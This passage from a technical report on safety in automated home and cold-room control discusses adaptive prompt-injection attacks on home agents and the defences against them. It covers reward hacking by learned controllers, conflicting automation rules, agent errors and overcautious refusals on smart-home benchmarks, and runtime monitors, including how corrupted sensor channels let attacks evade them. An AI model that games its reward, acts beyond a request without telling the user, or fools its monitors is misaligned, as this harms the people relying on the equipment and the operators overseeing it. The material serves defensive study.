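Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than those who use fixed attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence on one small model averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap on another model was about half as large. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

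Defences have done worse in larger comparisons. *AutoPI*, from November 2026, summarises two of them. In one, most of the twelve defences let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, although original tests of the majority had found rates near zero. In the other, attackers with full knowledge of the model beat each of the eight defences for agents more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also included a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people could watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls as they refined their attacks. A burglar trying to hijack a home's agent from outside would usually get less feedback. Even so, *AutoPI* describes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but are unlikely ever to eliminate it.

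### What confirmation costs

Asking the user before acting lets the user decide instead of the model, but it works only if the user understands the question and pays attention. The notification attack kept the user from understanding the question. It would probably help to have ordinary program code, rather than the model, write the question from the actual command, such as "Set cold room 2 to 10°C?". *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) warns that poisoned tool descriptions can also lead to unauthorised actions despite approval checks.

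Ensuring that the manager pays attention to each request is harder. If the cold room's agent asked for approval to adjust the setpoint every hour, the manager would receive 8,760 requests a year. If one were malicious, the manager would have to refuse it after approving thousands of others. Requiring approval only for setpoints outside 2 to 6°C might reduce this to a few requests a month, each worth checking.

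A system that often asks the user questions is not necessarily careful. The audio-visual model in the PromptShield tests asked the user in 14 to 17 of the 17 scenarios, depending on what information it had. But it changed its decision across five repeated runs in 16 of the 17 scenarios, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the questions to instability rather than caution. Google's published response gives no figures for how often its assistant asks users questions or how often they approve something by mistake.

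The user also has to confirm a command before the agent sends it. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, measured an average of 117 milliseconds between an agent's command and the confirmed change in a real home's lights, which is too short for a person to cancel. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. It would also do little for someone who is driving and only listening.

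### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A stricter approach limits what outside text can influence. Nassi and colleagues propose a rule that forbids the assistant from starting another agent after it has read outside content, unless the user confirms. Another of their rules compares two runs of the same request, with and without the outside content. If only the run with the content opens a window, the content must have caused it, and the assistant asks the user.

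Both rules would have interrupted the boiler attack, but they also interrupt useful work. The cold room's agent is supposed to change the setpoint based on the delivery note, so the two runs would differ for every legitimate delivery.

Limiting what the agent takes from the note would cause fewer interruptions. One model could read the note and return only a delivery time. Ordinary code would check that time and pass it to a second model, which would plan the cooling without access to the note. A hostile note could still make the agent cool the room at the wrong hour, but it could not make the agent set the temperature to 10°C. However, the agent could no longer respond to anything in the note that its developers had not foreseen.

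The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as the source of a text. For the Gemini assistants, though, researchers rated the benefit of separation rather than measuring it.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. If the function that changes the cold room's setpoint accepts only values from 2 to 6°C, a hijacked agent can warm the room to 6°C but no higher. If the agent has no function for defrosting or changing alarm thresholds, it cannot repeat what the attackers did in France.

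The closest large test supports enforcing such limits in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When the application's code checked each answer before the user received it, there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, a harmful command is harder to recognise than a secret. A smart home would normally be permitted to open a window, but a list of permitted functions cannot show whether the occupant wanted it open at that moment.

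Developers also have reasons to give agents more than the minimum access. Home Assistant offers language models a restricted interface that covers only selected devices and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agents a broader one so that the agents could repair failed automations and offline devices. They tested it in a controlled environment with both real and simulated devices.

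Limits on the agent's functions also can't stop an attacker who bypasses the agent. In the home that Zhan, Li and colleagues tested, the agents sent commands through MQTT, a common messaging protocol for connected devices. The message server accepted messages with a false sender, replays of old messages, and commands sent directly to safety-critical channels.

### Checking a command against the sensors

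A final check can compare the command with the state of the room. It might block a command to start a defrost when the air is already above 5°C, or to open a window at night when nobody is home. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

There is often enough time for an automatic check, but not for a person to make one. Zhan, Li and colleagues estimate that a door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move and a motorised valve one to two seconds. In their system, a command took 117 milliseconds to pass through and appear in the records, so a monitor could stop many mechanical devices partway. It would be too late for a solid-state relay, an electronic switch that acts in under 5 milliseconds, so the check for a heater on such a relay has to come before the command. Their measurements involved lights, and they did not test a monitor that intercepted a lock.

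Sensors could also correct an overcautious model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a motion or radar sensor should detect a possible fall and a model should then rule out false alarms. A selector that always chose correctly between the traditional detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 of the 17 cases (94%). But nobody has built that selector, and the researchers assumed the detectors' responses instead of using real sensor data.

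The check has to read the sensors directly. If it relied on the agent's summary of the room, a hostile note that could change the agent's command could also change the temperature the agent reported.

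## How does automated control defeat its own purpose without an attacker?

Permissions and sensor checks can stop a harmful command from a hijacked agent, but a controller that nobody has tampered with can issue the same command. Such self-defeating actions can happen when designers give the controller the wrong objective, two sensible rules work against each other, or an agent misunderstands an honest request.

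### When cooling costs more than spoiled food

Designers usually want a learned controller to save energy as well as hold a temperature, so they combine the two in one cost. For the cold room, the cost might be

d + λ × (degrees above 4°C)

where d is the compressor's share of running time and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much a degree of excess warmth counts. Training pushes the controller towards the lowest cost.

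If it is 20°C outside and d stays constant, the room settles at T = 20 − 40d. For any d up to 0.40, the air is then 16 − 40d degrees too warm, and the cost is

d + λ × (16 − 40d) = 16λ + (1 − 40λ) × d

When λ is below 1/40 (0.025), the last term grows with d, so any cooling raises the cost. The controller minimizes the cost by switching the compressor off and letting the room warm to 20°C.

| λ | Cost with the compressor off | Cost of holding 4°C | Cheapest choice |
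|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Off |
| 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No difference |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Hold 4°C |

The change is abrupt because the cost is linear in d, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Penalising the square of the excess would make the change gradual. With λ = 0.01, for example, the cost would then be lowest with the room 1.25°C too warm.

A weight that works today can also fail later. With the worn door seal from the first section, the leak is 0.03, holding 4°C takes d = 0.60, and the critical weight rises to 0.03 / 0.8 = 0.0375. At λ = 0.03, the cost is 0.60 with cooling and 0.48 with the compressor off, so a controller retrained on the new data would stop cooling. If the cost measured money instead of running time, a rise in electricity prices could have the same effect.

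Cost functions of this form are common. *SINERGYM* (2024), a testbed for building control, uses a weighted sum of power and discomfort by default, and *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* describes a penalty proportional to the temperature deviation as a standard choice. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that must work across different buildings, warns that performance is highly sensitive to the weights and that the right weights vary with the building and its equipment. To address this, it scales each term of the cost function by the results of a baseline controller in the same building.

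### Scores that leave something out

A penalty can also be wrong because of when it applies. Suppose the controller is penalized for excess warmth only during opening hours, and the shop closes for ten hours overnight. Holding the room at 4°C for those ten hours takes 240 minutes of compressor time. The controller can instead switch the compressor off at closing time and run it at full power for the last 26 minutes, which brings the room back to 4°C by opening time. This saves 214 minutes of compressor time without a penalty, but the food spends most of the night near 20°C.

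Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describing it as a situation in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call an imperfect reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce true performance, and they prove that this is almost impossible. If the controller may follow any policy, including random ones, an imperfect reward is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

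Even the cold room's cost with λ = 0.03 fails this test, although the right choice has the lowest cost. A half-trained controller that runs the compressor at 0.50 keeps the room at 0°C, at a cost of 0.50. Switching the compressor off warms the food to 20°C but lowers the cost to 0.48, so an engineer who watched only the cost would see an improvement.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The overnight example has a flawed reward, and counting every hour would fix it. Another system might lack a limit on defrosting. Defrosting always warms the room a little, so the penalty might exclude readings taken during a defrost. A controller that can start defrosts could then avoid the penalty by defrosting constantly. Allowing only a few defrosts a day would prevent this.

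More capable models may find such loopholes more often. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) simulated a motorway junction where smaller models let a car merge into the traffic, while larger ones exploited a flaw in the reward by stopping the car. A reward function that worked well with one controller therefore needs to be tested again when a stronger controller replaces it.

### Evidence from simulated buildings

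Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, trained a controller on a simulator calibrated to a two-storey office in California. The reward weights comfort at 0.2 and energy and carbon at 0.4 each, and it counts comfort only in occupied rooms. The best policy was the simplest one, which kept the air and hot-water setpoints at their lowest permitted values all day. It cost $35.51 a day, compared with $41.27 for the building's ordinary schedule.

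The simulation covered a mild July day, when the sun and the building's stored heat kept the rooms comfortable. Li and Zhang expect that the boiler would have to run in colder weather. Since the rooms needed no heating that day, their test cannot show whether the weight on comfort is high enough, and the same weight might leave people cold in January.

The objective also contained an unintended error. A learner that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per five-minute step looks about eight hours ahead. But the simulator applied its own factor of 0.9, and the combined factor of 0.891 shortened the horizon to about 46 minutes, which is too short to prepare for people arriving in the morning.

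*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested two learning algorithms and one conventional optimiser in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump, each with 12 different weights on the comfort penalty. At the largest weight, the three differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the weighted penalty with a strict limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%. The form of the comfort requirement therefore affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. Designers often choose these weights informally. The paper cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

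An unsuitable reward weight can also waste energy. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a learned controller improved comfort in simulated buildings in London and New York, but energy use rose by nearly as much, as measured by the controller's reward. That would defeat the purpose if an owner had installed it to save energy.

There is much less evidence from real buildings, and most of it concerns savings. In one field trial that Liebeskind and colleagues cite, learned control of an occupied house saved 20.9% of its energy and a conventional optimiser saved 18.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. None of these studies documents an installed controller that stopped heating or cooling because of a badly chosen weight. Such cases may be rare, or staff may notice a cold office and change the weight without publishing anything.

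### Limits in place of weights

A hard constraint on temperature removes the need to choose a weight. The cold room's controller would look for the smallest d that keeps the air at or below 4°C, which is 0.40 with a sound door seal and 0.60 with a worn one. It could no longer let the food get warm to save money on electricity.

Designers often implement a hard constraint as a penalty with a very large weight. If the weight is above a certain threshold, a penalty proportional to the excess gives exactly the same answer as a strict limit. That threshold is 0.025 in the cold room, but it is harder to calculate for a real building. Liebeskind and colleagues set the weight at 1,000 for their conventional optimiser. Their learners adjusted the weight during training, raising it for as long as they predicted violations.

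In the cold room example, λ starts at 0 and rises after each trial by 0.001 for every degree the room is too warm. With λ = 0, the compressor stays off and the room is 16°C too warm, so λ becomes 0.016. That is still too low, so the next trial has the same result and λ becomes 0.032, which is enough to hold 4°C. If the seal then wears out, one more failed trial raises λ to 0.048, above the new threshold of 0.0375. This adjustment should be done in a simulator, since each failed trial in the real room would spoil the goods.

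Strict limits have drawbacks too. In the Brussels house, they used more energy than the largest ordinary weight, though they broke the comfort limits less. As the weight increased, the energy needed to avoid each further degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold. An office may reasonably accept a slightly cool morning to save that energy, but a vaccine store may not.

Sometimes no command can satisfy the limit. If a delivery has warmed the cold room to 7°C, even full power takes six minutes to bring the air back to 4°C. The designers have to decide what the controller does in the meantime, and here the obvious choice is to cool as fast as possible. The limit also has to apply overnight, because even a strict limit would permit the warm nights if it applied only while the shop was open.

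Designers can combine the two approaches by making the essential requirement a limit and weighing only the other goals against each other. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a system that treats indoor air quality as a limit, which guarantees enough ventilation whatever the learned policy does.

### Sensible rules that work against each other

A home or shop may run dozens of automations, each with its own trigger and command. Suppose one rule opens a bathroom window when the humidity passes 60%, and another switches on the heater when the air falls below 20°C. When someone takes a shower on a winter morning, the window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on. If the open window triples the rate of heat loss, the heater must supply three times as much heat to hold 20°C. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so someone reading them one at a time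 will find nothing wrong.

Such a conflict can also sustain itself. Suppose the cold room opens a vent to the outside when its air is too humid, and the open vent raises the leak from 0.02 to 0.06. Under the fixed rule, the compressor's share rises to 0.86, but the air still warms to 8.6°C. Air at 20°C usually carries more moisture than air at 4°C can hold, so the vent makes the room damper and therefore stays open.

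*From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 267 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. The study groups conflicts by what the apps share: a device, a physical medium or a software variable. The window and the heater share a medium, the air, so software that looks only for contradictory commands to one device would miss their conflict.

Li, Ban and colleagues used fuzz testing, which means feeding a system many varied inputs and watching for failures. They simulated one room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, using real outdoor weather data from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model acting as the occupant adjusted the devices. Every minute, a program checked ten safety rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together.

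Without a simulated occupant, the home broke only four of the ten rules, and rarely. Adding an occupant made violations of every rule more frequent. The most vulnerable rules were those that keep temperature and humidity within range and the one that keeps the window closed when everyone is out. Most violations without an occupant came in cold weather, so a home that passes a test in summer may fail in winter.

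These frequencies are poor estimates of how often violations occur in real homes. The simulated occupants were small models from 2023, and the researchers did not compare them with people. The sample answer they gave the models also contradicts itself, putting the room at 0°C in one line and at the 16°C threshold in another. Some of the violations may therefore reflect model errors more than realistic behaviour.

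One of the ten rules also has a formula that doesn't match its wording. The wording says the heater should be off when the temperature is high and nobody is home, but the formula requires it to be off when either is true. If a family goes away during a freezing week, the formula would keep the heater off, and the pipes may burst.

Before a rule goes live, a useful check would list what triggers each rule, which device it switches and how that device changes the air. Software can then flag any new rule whose effect could trigger or undo another, and simulate all the rules together over a year of weather. But the check only finds problems that someone has thought to forbid. None of the ten rules prohibits heating with the window open while people are at home, so the check could run for six simulated years without reporting the bathroom example.

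### Agents that act on the wrong device

Language-model agents make a different kind of mistake. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to warm a kitchen using a heat pump that did not exist. Instead of telling the user, the model switched on the heat pump in the living room. It had permission and the command worked, but this did not warm the kitchen.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions. Some instructions are invalid because the device or function doesn't exist. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did worst on instructions that mix valid and invalid requests, with about six requests per instruction on average. With four worked examples in its input, it succeeded on 38% of these, compared with 84% of valid instructions for a single device. Without the examples,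 it succeeded on only 0.2% of the mixed instructions.

An instruction counts toward that 38% only if every operation is right. The same run has an F1 of 86%. Precision is the share of the model's operations that are correct, recall is the share of the required operations that it produced, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If every instruction called for six operations and the model always got five right and one wrong, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 83%, but its success rate would be zero.

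The two figures for o3-mini are consistent. If each operation independently had an 86% chance of being right, all six would be right about 40% of the time. The success rate is more relevant to someone who asks an assistant to lock the doors, set the alarm and turn off the oven.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, at Oregon State University, tested six newer or cheaper models on 250 instructions from the same mixed category. Their best result was an F1 of 89.9%, from a Grok 4 model with automatically optimised prompts. The earlier best F1 was 86%, and the difference of about four points is smaller than the study's own margin of 6.2. They cite the earlier 38% success rate as their reason for choosing this category, but that figure can't be compared with their results because the study reports no success rates.

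| Test | Model | Measure | An easier task | A harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HomeBench* | o3-mini, with examples | Success rate | One valid command: 84% | Valid and invalid requests mixed: 38% |
| *SimuHome* | GPT-5.1 | Success rate | Explicit device control: 86% | Making two devices finish on time: 56% |
| *SMH-Bench* (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success rate | A single clear command: 94% | Setting up automations: 64% |
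| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez | A Grok 4 model | F1 | Several devices: 89.9% | Responding to failures: 48.6% |

*SMH-Bench*, from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, compares 13 models on 1,100 simulated tasks. A task normally counts as a success only if the agent also leaves all other devices unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 85%. Tasks were harder in homes with more devices. Given a summary of the whole home at the start, Gemini succeeded on 95% of tasks in small homes but 84% in a home with 135 devices, while a small Qwen model dropped from 73% to 47%.

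None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Stronger reasoning may well help. In *SimuHome*, when users gave contradictory times for a scheduled action, GPT-4.1 recognised the contradiction in 12% of cases and GPT-5.1 in all of them. But GPT-5.1 took more than 100 seconds on the most demanding tasks, which is slow for household controls such as lights.

### Responding to failures

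Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tested how models respond to failures in the home, such as a power outage, an automation that stops halfway, sensors that disagree or a lost cloud service. Across the six models and four ways of using them, F1 ranged from 33% to 49%. The uncertainty is large because there were only 25 test cases. The best result, 48.6%, has a 95% interval of about 39% to 59%.

The researchers conclude that agents working in a loop generally did better on these cases than models that answered once, and they recommend loops for responding to failures. The differences are too small to establish this. The loop raised the Grok model's score from 47.0 to 48.6%, well within the interval, and one smaller model's score fell from 41 to 33% with the more elaborate of the two loops. The 25 cases cover ten kinds of failure, with only two or three cases of each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the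 cases and the researchers checked them by hand, so they may not resemble faults in real homes.

The live trial adds little evidence about harm because the researchers deliberately left out critical devices. An agent that misjudges a light causes a minor nuisance, but the same error with a cold room's compressor could cost thousands of euros.

### Asking, declining and trying the plan first

Asking a question helps when a request is vague. In *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61% of ambiguous requests correctly when it had to answer from a summary of the home, and 91% when it could inspect devices and work in steps. Many of these tasks require the agent to decide whether to act or ask for missing details. Questions helped less in *SimuHome*, where GPT-4.1 could ask the user and also received feedback after failures. Its success rate on indirect requests such as "it feels sticky" rose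 from 44% to at most 54%.

Declining impossible requests is easier to teach than scheduling. Seo and colleagues trained two open models on 204 successful examples, which improved their recognition of impossible requests by up to 26 percentage points but improved their scheduling much less. However, an agent that refuses too often can still score well on declining. In *HomeBench*, 39% of the test instructions are invalid requests for a single device, so a program that refused everything would have beaten ten of the 13 models when they had no worked examples. GPT-4o also rejected a valid request to dim a light because the light was off.

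Scheduled actions are a particular problem because the agent gets no immediate feedback. In *SimuHome*, as on real platforms, the agent receives confirmation that the home has accepted the schedule, but not that the commands will work when they run. With immediate commands, more than 40% of the successful attempts included an error that the model corrected after reading the error message. Asking the model to review its schedule corrected at most 18.5% of failures. When the system reported a failure immediately, the model recovered in 55 to 67% of cases, but a real home would need some way to detect the failure.

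Seo and colleagues suggest that agents test their plans in a fast simulation before carrying them out. The cold room's formula would be enough for a simple simulation. If an agent plans to stop the compressor for an hour to save electricity, the formula predicts a final temperature of 15.2°C, and ordinary code can reject the plan. A 12-minute stop would pass, because the predicted temperature is only 7.4°C.

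That prediction assumes the door seal is sound. If the seal were worn, the air would be at 8.9°C after the same 12 minutes. The operator could allow for this by testing each plan against the worst leak the room might plausibly have, though this would also reject some harmless plans.

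## Can a simple fallback contain a controller that cannot be trusted?

Because no simulation can cover every situation that a learned policy will encounter, runtime assurance pairs an unverified controller with a monitor and a verified fallback. The controller runs the plant, and the monitor switches control to the fallback before the plant crosses a limit. The switch doesn't depend on why the controller is misbehaving, so the same design can contain a poisoned policy, a hijacked agent or a policy with a badly chosen reward.

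### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software safely while a plant was running. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

In the cold room, the learned policy would normally choose the compressor's share d. The fallback could be a single rule that runs the compressor at full power until the air is back at 4°C. The monitor would compare the air temperature with a fixed trigger temperature, and a switch would pass either the policy's command or the fallback's to the compressor.

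Engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this work doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the protective layer around learned controllers because realistic learned controllers still can't be completely verified.

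However, the design adds components that can fail and that an attacker can target, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job. The cold room's fixed rule may well be good enough. A learned policy with a fallback makes sense there only if it saves enough on electricity to pay for the extra parts.

### When the monitor has to act

The safe set contains every state within the limits, here air at or below 8°C. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within those limits. (Hobbs and colleagues call the first the constraint set and the second the safe set.) In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that Simplex therefore switches at the edge of the recoverable set, which it calls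 the recovery region.

If the cold room's fallback acted at once, the two sets would be the same. At 8°C the leak adds 0.24°C a minute and the compressor at full power removes 0.8°C, so the air starts cooling immediately. But suppose the fallback needs five minutes to take effect, perhaps because the compressor must rest between starts. If the policy has wrongly switched the compressor off, air at temperature T warms during those five minutes to

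20 − (20 − T) × 0.98⁵

Setting this equal to 8 gives 20 − T = 12 / 0.904 = 13.3, so the monitor must act by about 6.7°C.

This trigger depends on the model. With the worn door seal, the monitor would have to act by 6.0°C. If the thermometer could also read 0.3°C too low, the monitor would have to act by the time it reads 5.7°C. A cautious operator would choose the lowest figure, but ordinary warm deliveries would then set off the fallback more often.

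A monitor can also calculate the recoverable set while the system runs, by simulating the fallback before it accepts each command. Suppose the air is at 6.5°C and the policy commands another minute without cooling. The air would warm to 6.77°C in that minute and to 8.04°C during the five-minute delay that follows, so the monitor rejects the command. This method adapts easily to new conditions, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead it simulates.

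Such checks can make a verified fallback unnecessary. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that a system can stay safe with two unverified controllers if it checks their plans while running. If the second controller fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead give a mobile robot several fallback controllers to switch between, which lets the unverified controller operate over a wider range. They report that the design stayed safe when they injected faults.

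The designers also have to decide when the fallback should return control to the main controller. Suppose the fallback acts instantly but returns control as soon as the air is below 6.7°C. One minute at full power cools the air to about 6.2°C, the faulty policy switches the compressor off again, and two minutes later the air is back at 6.7°C. The compressor would start every three minutes, which wears it out. If the fallback keeps control until the air reaches 4°C, the compressor starts about every 15 minutes. Some systems wait for a person to reset them, so that someone investigates the fault.

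### Blocking an action or adjusting it

A shield lets the controller keep running but blocks individual unsafe actions. For each state and action, it returns 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 if it is not. Suppose the cold room's policy can choose off, half power or full power, and at 6.7°C it would choose them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the shield blocks "off", the policy chooses half power 75% of the time and full power 25%.

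*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) requires a shield to block only actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation and to always leave at least one action available. If an imperfect shield blocks every action, a default policy has to take over, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes. An imperfect shield can also block safe actions that would have been the best choice.

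When outcomes are partly random, an operator can choose how much risk to accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in small simulated worlds, including one in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. A shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, and the threshold determines how far the agent stays from the lava.

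A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number h that is zero at the limit and positive inside it, such as h = 8 − T. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use such functions as constraints in an optimisation that the controller solves while running. A filter built this way picks the command closest to the one that the main controller wanted, as long as h does not shrink too fast. If h may shrink by at most a tenth each minute, the cold room's command must satisfy

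0.02 × (20 − T) − 0.8 × d ≤ 0.1 × (8 − T)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.1 × T − 0.5. Below 5°C, the filter changes nothing. The table shows the compressor's share when a faulty policy keeps asking for "off" and each method acts without delay.

| Air temperature | Switch to the fallback at 6.7°C | Shield with three power levels | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6°C | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
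| 7°C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8°C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The barrier filter is the gentlest, but it never brings the room back to 4°C. The air slowly warms towards 8°C and stays there for as long as the policy is faulty. If the food can tolerate 8°C for an hour but not for a week, the limit has to be lower or account for how long the air stays warm.

The factor of 0.1 determines how early the filter intervenes. With a factor of 0.5, it would do nothing until 7.5°C and then raise the share steeply. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters based on precomputed safe regions typically act only at the boundary, and they add a similar adjustable factor to such a filter.

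Barrier filters can also fail to find a command that meets every requirement. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which safety requirements conflict with what the actuators can do. If another rule caps the compressor at 0.20 while electricity is expensive, no command satisfies both rules above 7°C. The filter then needs its own fallback or a rule for which requirement takes priority.

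### Limits that software cannot override

The oldest form of runtime assurance uses no software. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an interlock that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving. A bimetal switch in the supply cable can limit a cold room's defrost heater in a similar way. Its two bonded metal strips bend as they warm and break the circuit at a set temperature.

Such a switch is useful because the heater acts too fast for a monitor that needs five minutes. With the heater on, air at 4°C reaches 8.4°C in that time. The monitor would have to act by 3.5°C, which is below the setpoint, so it would never let the policy run. A bimetal switch set to 10°C would stop the heater after about seven minutes. The attackers in France changed defrost parameters over the network, but nobody could change the switch's setting that way.

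Cutting off the heater prevents a fire but doesn't cool the food. If the compressor were also off, the air would still warm from 10 to 15°C in about 34 minutes. A second switch, wired in parallel with the one the software controls, could start the compressor above 7°C. The heater's cut-out would still be needed, because with the heater on, a compressor at full power would only hold the air at 10°C.

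The review *Physical AI* (2026) mentions motor electronics, a separate controller and other independent hardware as ways to provide protection on the equipment itself. A purely mechanical limit can't adjust to circumstances, and a technician has to visit every shop to change it. It can also stick, so it needs regular testing.

### The monitor reads sensors too

Everything except the mechanical switch assumes that the monitor receives the true temperature. In the earlier example, the thermometer reads 6°C low, so when the air is at 10°C, a monitor with a trigger at 6.7°C receives 4°C and never acts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee depends on the fallback and the switching logic running correctly. If all three run on one gateway, an intruder who controls it also controls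 the fallback and the switching logic.

Checking the monitor's inputs for broken sensors can also create a vulnerability. The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because bad data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. An attacker who could make a sensor look broken might therefore be able to disable such a protection.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) determines when a monitor can be relied on despite false readings. It studies a mobile phone network in which a learned policy shifts traffic between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve. A fallback takes over when a cell approaches overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

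The theorem concerns a monitor that intervenes only when the plant has left its normal operating range. Without measurement noise, such a monitor guarantees safety against an attacker who controls q channels if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q determine the safety-relevant quantity. This is a weaker form of sparse observability, because the monitor doesn't need the whole state of the plant. The theorem assumes a linear model and no reaction delay. It also assumes that the attacker always controls the same channels and can influence the learned policy.

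If the condition fails, some safe and unsafe histories produce identical measurements, and no monitor that reads only those measurements can tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Al-Eryani constructed such a case in a simulated ring of six cells, with six channels from phones and two trusted counters. This network could tolerate one corrupted channel. With two corrupted, a monitor that accepted the wrong explanation estimated a load deviation of less than a tenth of the limit. The true deviation passed the limit after 16 steps and eventually reached 53 times the limit, but the monitor never switched to the fallback.

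The number of false channels that a monitor can tolerate also depends on what counts as unsafe. In the same ring, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if every cell mattered, two if only one cell mattered and three if only the total load mattered. But it could also tolerate only one when the limit applied to three alternating cells, so a narrower definition of unsafe does not always help.

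### What trusted sensors add

An attacker who owns phones can't write to a counter inside a base station. The table, from the same ring of cells, shows how much it helps if the monitor can rely on such a counter.

| Trusted counters | Tolerable false channels if any channel may be false | Tolerable false channels if only phone channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
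| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the tolerable number rises from two to six, which is every phone channel in the model. Three counters can determine the state by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the phones. With only two, the monitor still needs the phones and gains nothing from knowing that the counters are genuine.

A more cautious monitor does not need this condition. It considers every state that fits the measurements and switches to the fallback if any of them is outside the normal range. Without noise, it never misses a dangerous state, and in the simulated attack it switched after 13 steps, when the load was still well within the limit. However, it may also interrupt a plant that is safe.

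In either design, an attacker who influences the learned policy can still trigger the fallback by pushing the plant to the point where the monitor is designed to switch. In the cold room, a hijacked policy could repeatedly let the air warm to 6.7°C. The food would stay safe, but the shop would lose the savings the policy was meant to provide.

Al-Eryani applies the same argument to monitors that compare the messages of several AI agents and trust those that agree. Such a monitor has no measurement beyond the attacker's reach, so it can't tolerate even one false channel. In a simulation, no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 while the network left its safe range, because every agent drew the right conclusion from the data it received. The score of an agent that was simply wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

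This is a single-author preprint about radio networks, and its code was not yet public when it appeared. The figures of two and six come from one small simulated network and are sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of about 0.14% changed the calculated tolerance from one channel to three. The attacker also needs an accurate model. A 1% error in the attacker's model made the attack detectable in 92% of trials.

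The same reasoning applies to other linear systems, including the cold room. Safety there depends on a single temperature, so one thermometer that the attacker can't influence is enough, no matter how many others give false readings. It should be wired directly to the monitor, not through the gateway. A pocket of cold air could still make it read colder than the rest of the room.

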